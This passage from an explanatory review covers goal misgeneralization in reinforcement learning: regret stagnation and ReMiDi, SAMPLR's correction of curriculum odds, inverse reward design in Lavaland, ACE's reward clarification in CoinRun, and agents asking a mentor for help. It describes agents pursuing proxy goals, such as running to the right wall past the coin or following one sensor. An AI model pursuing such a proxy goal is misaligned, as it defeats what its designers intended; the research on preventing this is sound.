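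Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by adding a term to the permitted shortfall. The term is the regret that no policy can avoid in the worst case minus the regret that no policy can avoid in deployment. With 99 percent of the coins on the right, these are 0.1 and 0.01, so the guarantee allows an extra loss of 0.09, which is exactly what an agent loses by following the glimpse.

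Unavoidable regret can also stop an agent from learning. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this regret stagnation. In one experiment, the adversary could choose ordinary mazes or T-shaped ones. The T-shaped mazes all looked the same to the agent, but the goal could be on either side. A correct turn earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that guessed had an average return of 0 and a regret of 1. Regret in the ordinary mazes could not exceed 0.9. Replay therefore trained the agent almost entirely on T-shaped mazes, where it had nothing more to learn, and it did poorly in ordinary ones.

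The result was even clearer in a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. The adversary decided whether to show the agent the correct lever. Pulling it earned 1 if the answer was shown and 10 if it was hidden, while pulling a wrong lever earned −1 or −10. An agent that guesses when the answer is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, while one that always pulls a wrong lever when the answer is shown has a regret of only 2. Replay hardly ever showed the answer, and the trained agent could not use it when it was visible.

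These are capability failures, but the same mechanism could preserve a wrong goal. The adversary may never choose levels that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one if those levels have less regret than levels where the agent can only guess.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains agents in stages. When a stage ends, it sets aside the levels that the adversary has been choosing and starts again with levels that the agent can tell apart from them. Later stages do not change the agent's behaviour in situations that also occur in the levels set aside. ReMiDi agents pulled the correct lever every time they could see it. In a test with a simulated walking robot that sometimes faced unlearnable tasks, they scored 344, compared with 126 for replay.

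To do this, ReMiDi requires information about which observations can occur in which levels, which may be impractical to obtain outside simple simulations. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce stagnation, which they acknowledge has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that current regret estimates are imprecise. More accurate estimates would help in Keys and Chests but could make stagnation more common.

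### Curricula that distort the odds

The adversary's choice of levels also changes how often hidden conditions occur in training. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot see ice on the road in advance. A curriculum that concentrates on icy roads could produce a car that drives slowly in all weather, because the distribution of training levels acts as a prior.

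In one experiment, an agent crossed up to eight rooms and then ate either an apple or a banana, without knowing which was correct in that level. The apple was correct 70 percent of the time and worth 3, while the banana was correct 30 percent of the time and worth 10, so always choosing the banana earned 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple. Because the adversary chose levels for high regret, it kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and agents trained by replay did worse than those trained by domain randomization. Results improved when the adversary controlled only the rooms and the program picked the correct fruit at the true 70/30 odds.

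This simple correction stops the adversary from giving the agent extra practice with rare hidden conditions. Jiang and colleagues' fuller method, SAMPLR, lets the adversary choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, it copies the car's state into a second simulator and redraws the ice using the true odds given what has happened so far. The agent learns from the outcome in the second simulator.

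They tested this on simulated racing tracks where, on average, about 6 percent of the surface was icy:

| Training method | Average score, true amount of ice | Average score, 40% ice |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 581 | 95 |
| Replay | 543 | 43 |
| Replay, ice drawn at its true rate | 618 | 75 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

Replay gave the agent less ice than domain randomization did, probably because dry tracks allow higher scores and therefore more regret. Contrary to what the introductory example might suggest, the agent did not become overcautious. So an adversary can show the agent too little of a rare danger as well as too much. SAMPLR did much better on very icy tracks without losing performance in normal conditions, but it requires knowledge of the true odds and a simulator that can be reset to any state.

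### Treating the reward as evidence

Training on more levels is not enough if the reward may be wrong in new ones. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, a designer expects a robot to meet only dirt and grass, and she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The reward doesn't cover lava because she never thought of it.

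The method assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments she has in mind. Write $w^*$ for the importance she really gives to each feature, such as time spent on grass, and $\tilde w$ for the weights she wrote down. The probability that she would write $\tilde w$ is then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

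Here $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of the path $\xi$ that the robot takes there under $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into probabilities for $w^*$. No training path crosses lava, so the robot can't infer from the written reward whether the designer would mind it crossing lava.

The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose lava is equally likely to give a reward of 10 or −10, and crossing it saves four steps that each give −1. The lava's expected reward is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, so it goes around.

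The experiments used Lavaland, a grid world with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in the test. The robot avoided the lava reliably when its input had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. It also did well with raw sensor readings and no lava indicator. All the methods did much worse when the robot first ran its readings through a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, since the classifier could label lava as a target.

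One version of Lavaland contained the kind of correlation that creates proxy goals. In training, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain, and the written reward relied on one of them. In the test, some squares registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took the reward literally could go to those squares, while the cautious robot went to a square that registered as a target on both.

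A robot that is cautious about everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also requires the robot to plan with an explicit reward function, which the CoinRun agents never had. It assumes that this function is a weighted sum of features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had not yet tested the method with human designers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward need not be among those the designer could have written. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the same idea and reports that dividing up reward design makes it easier for designers.

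### Asking which reward was meant

Asking a person a short question can settle which goal an agent should pursue when the training levels leave it ambiguous. In *CoinRun*, a paper named after the game, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this with an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). ACE first trained on standard levels, with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving rewards. By comparing the new images with the old ones, it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

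A person could then look at a typical image for each candidate and choose the one that showed success. This supplied a single bit of information. ACE trained for another 100,000 steps using its own estimate of the chosen reward, and the team tested it on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
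| ACE, maximizing the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

The standard agent barely beat one that ignored the screen. ACE also went back for coins in places where the standard agent kept jumping against the final wall. Some of ACE's improvement may have come from extra practice in the new levels, but the choice between the candidates clearly mattered.

ACE needs a sample of the new levels to form its candidate rewards, and the person can only choose well if the right reward is among those candidates. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check why it found these two candidates rather than, for example, "touch something round".

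### Asking a mentor for help

An agent could also ask for help during deployment, without having seen the new levels before. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tried this in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

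The researchers first had the agent request help when it was uncertain, for example when no action had a high probability. They tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels, and the agent did better with each of them than with no help. However, it rarely requested help when it reached the misplaced coin. It usually did so after it had run past the coin and reached the far wall, and the level had failed to end.

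Asking at random moments worked better, probably because the mentor then stepped in earlier. The team also tried a program that detects unusual inputs. When it used the agent's internal representation of the screen, it did about as well as random asking, but its requests seemed unrelated to the coin.

Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on levels with moved coins to find out how much better the timing could be. Each decided at every step whether the agent or the mentor should act. Both far outperformed the other methods, so the timing could be much better. The controller that received the screen image called the mentor in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller that received only the agent's internal representation called the mentor in 6.1 percent of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4 percent when it wasn't. It had learned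 to call the mentor near ledges, where coins often lay.

The researchers infer that the agent did not internally represent the coin, which training had never required it to detect. A generator that never varies an object's position may therefore produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal and lacks the information needed to notice a change.
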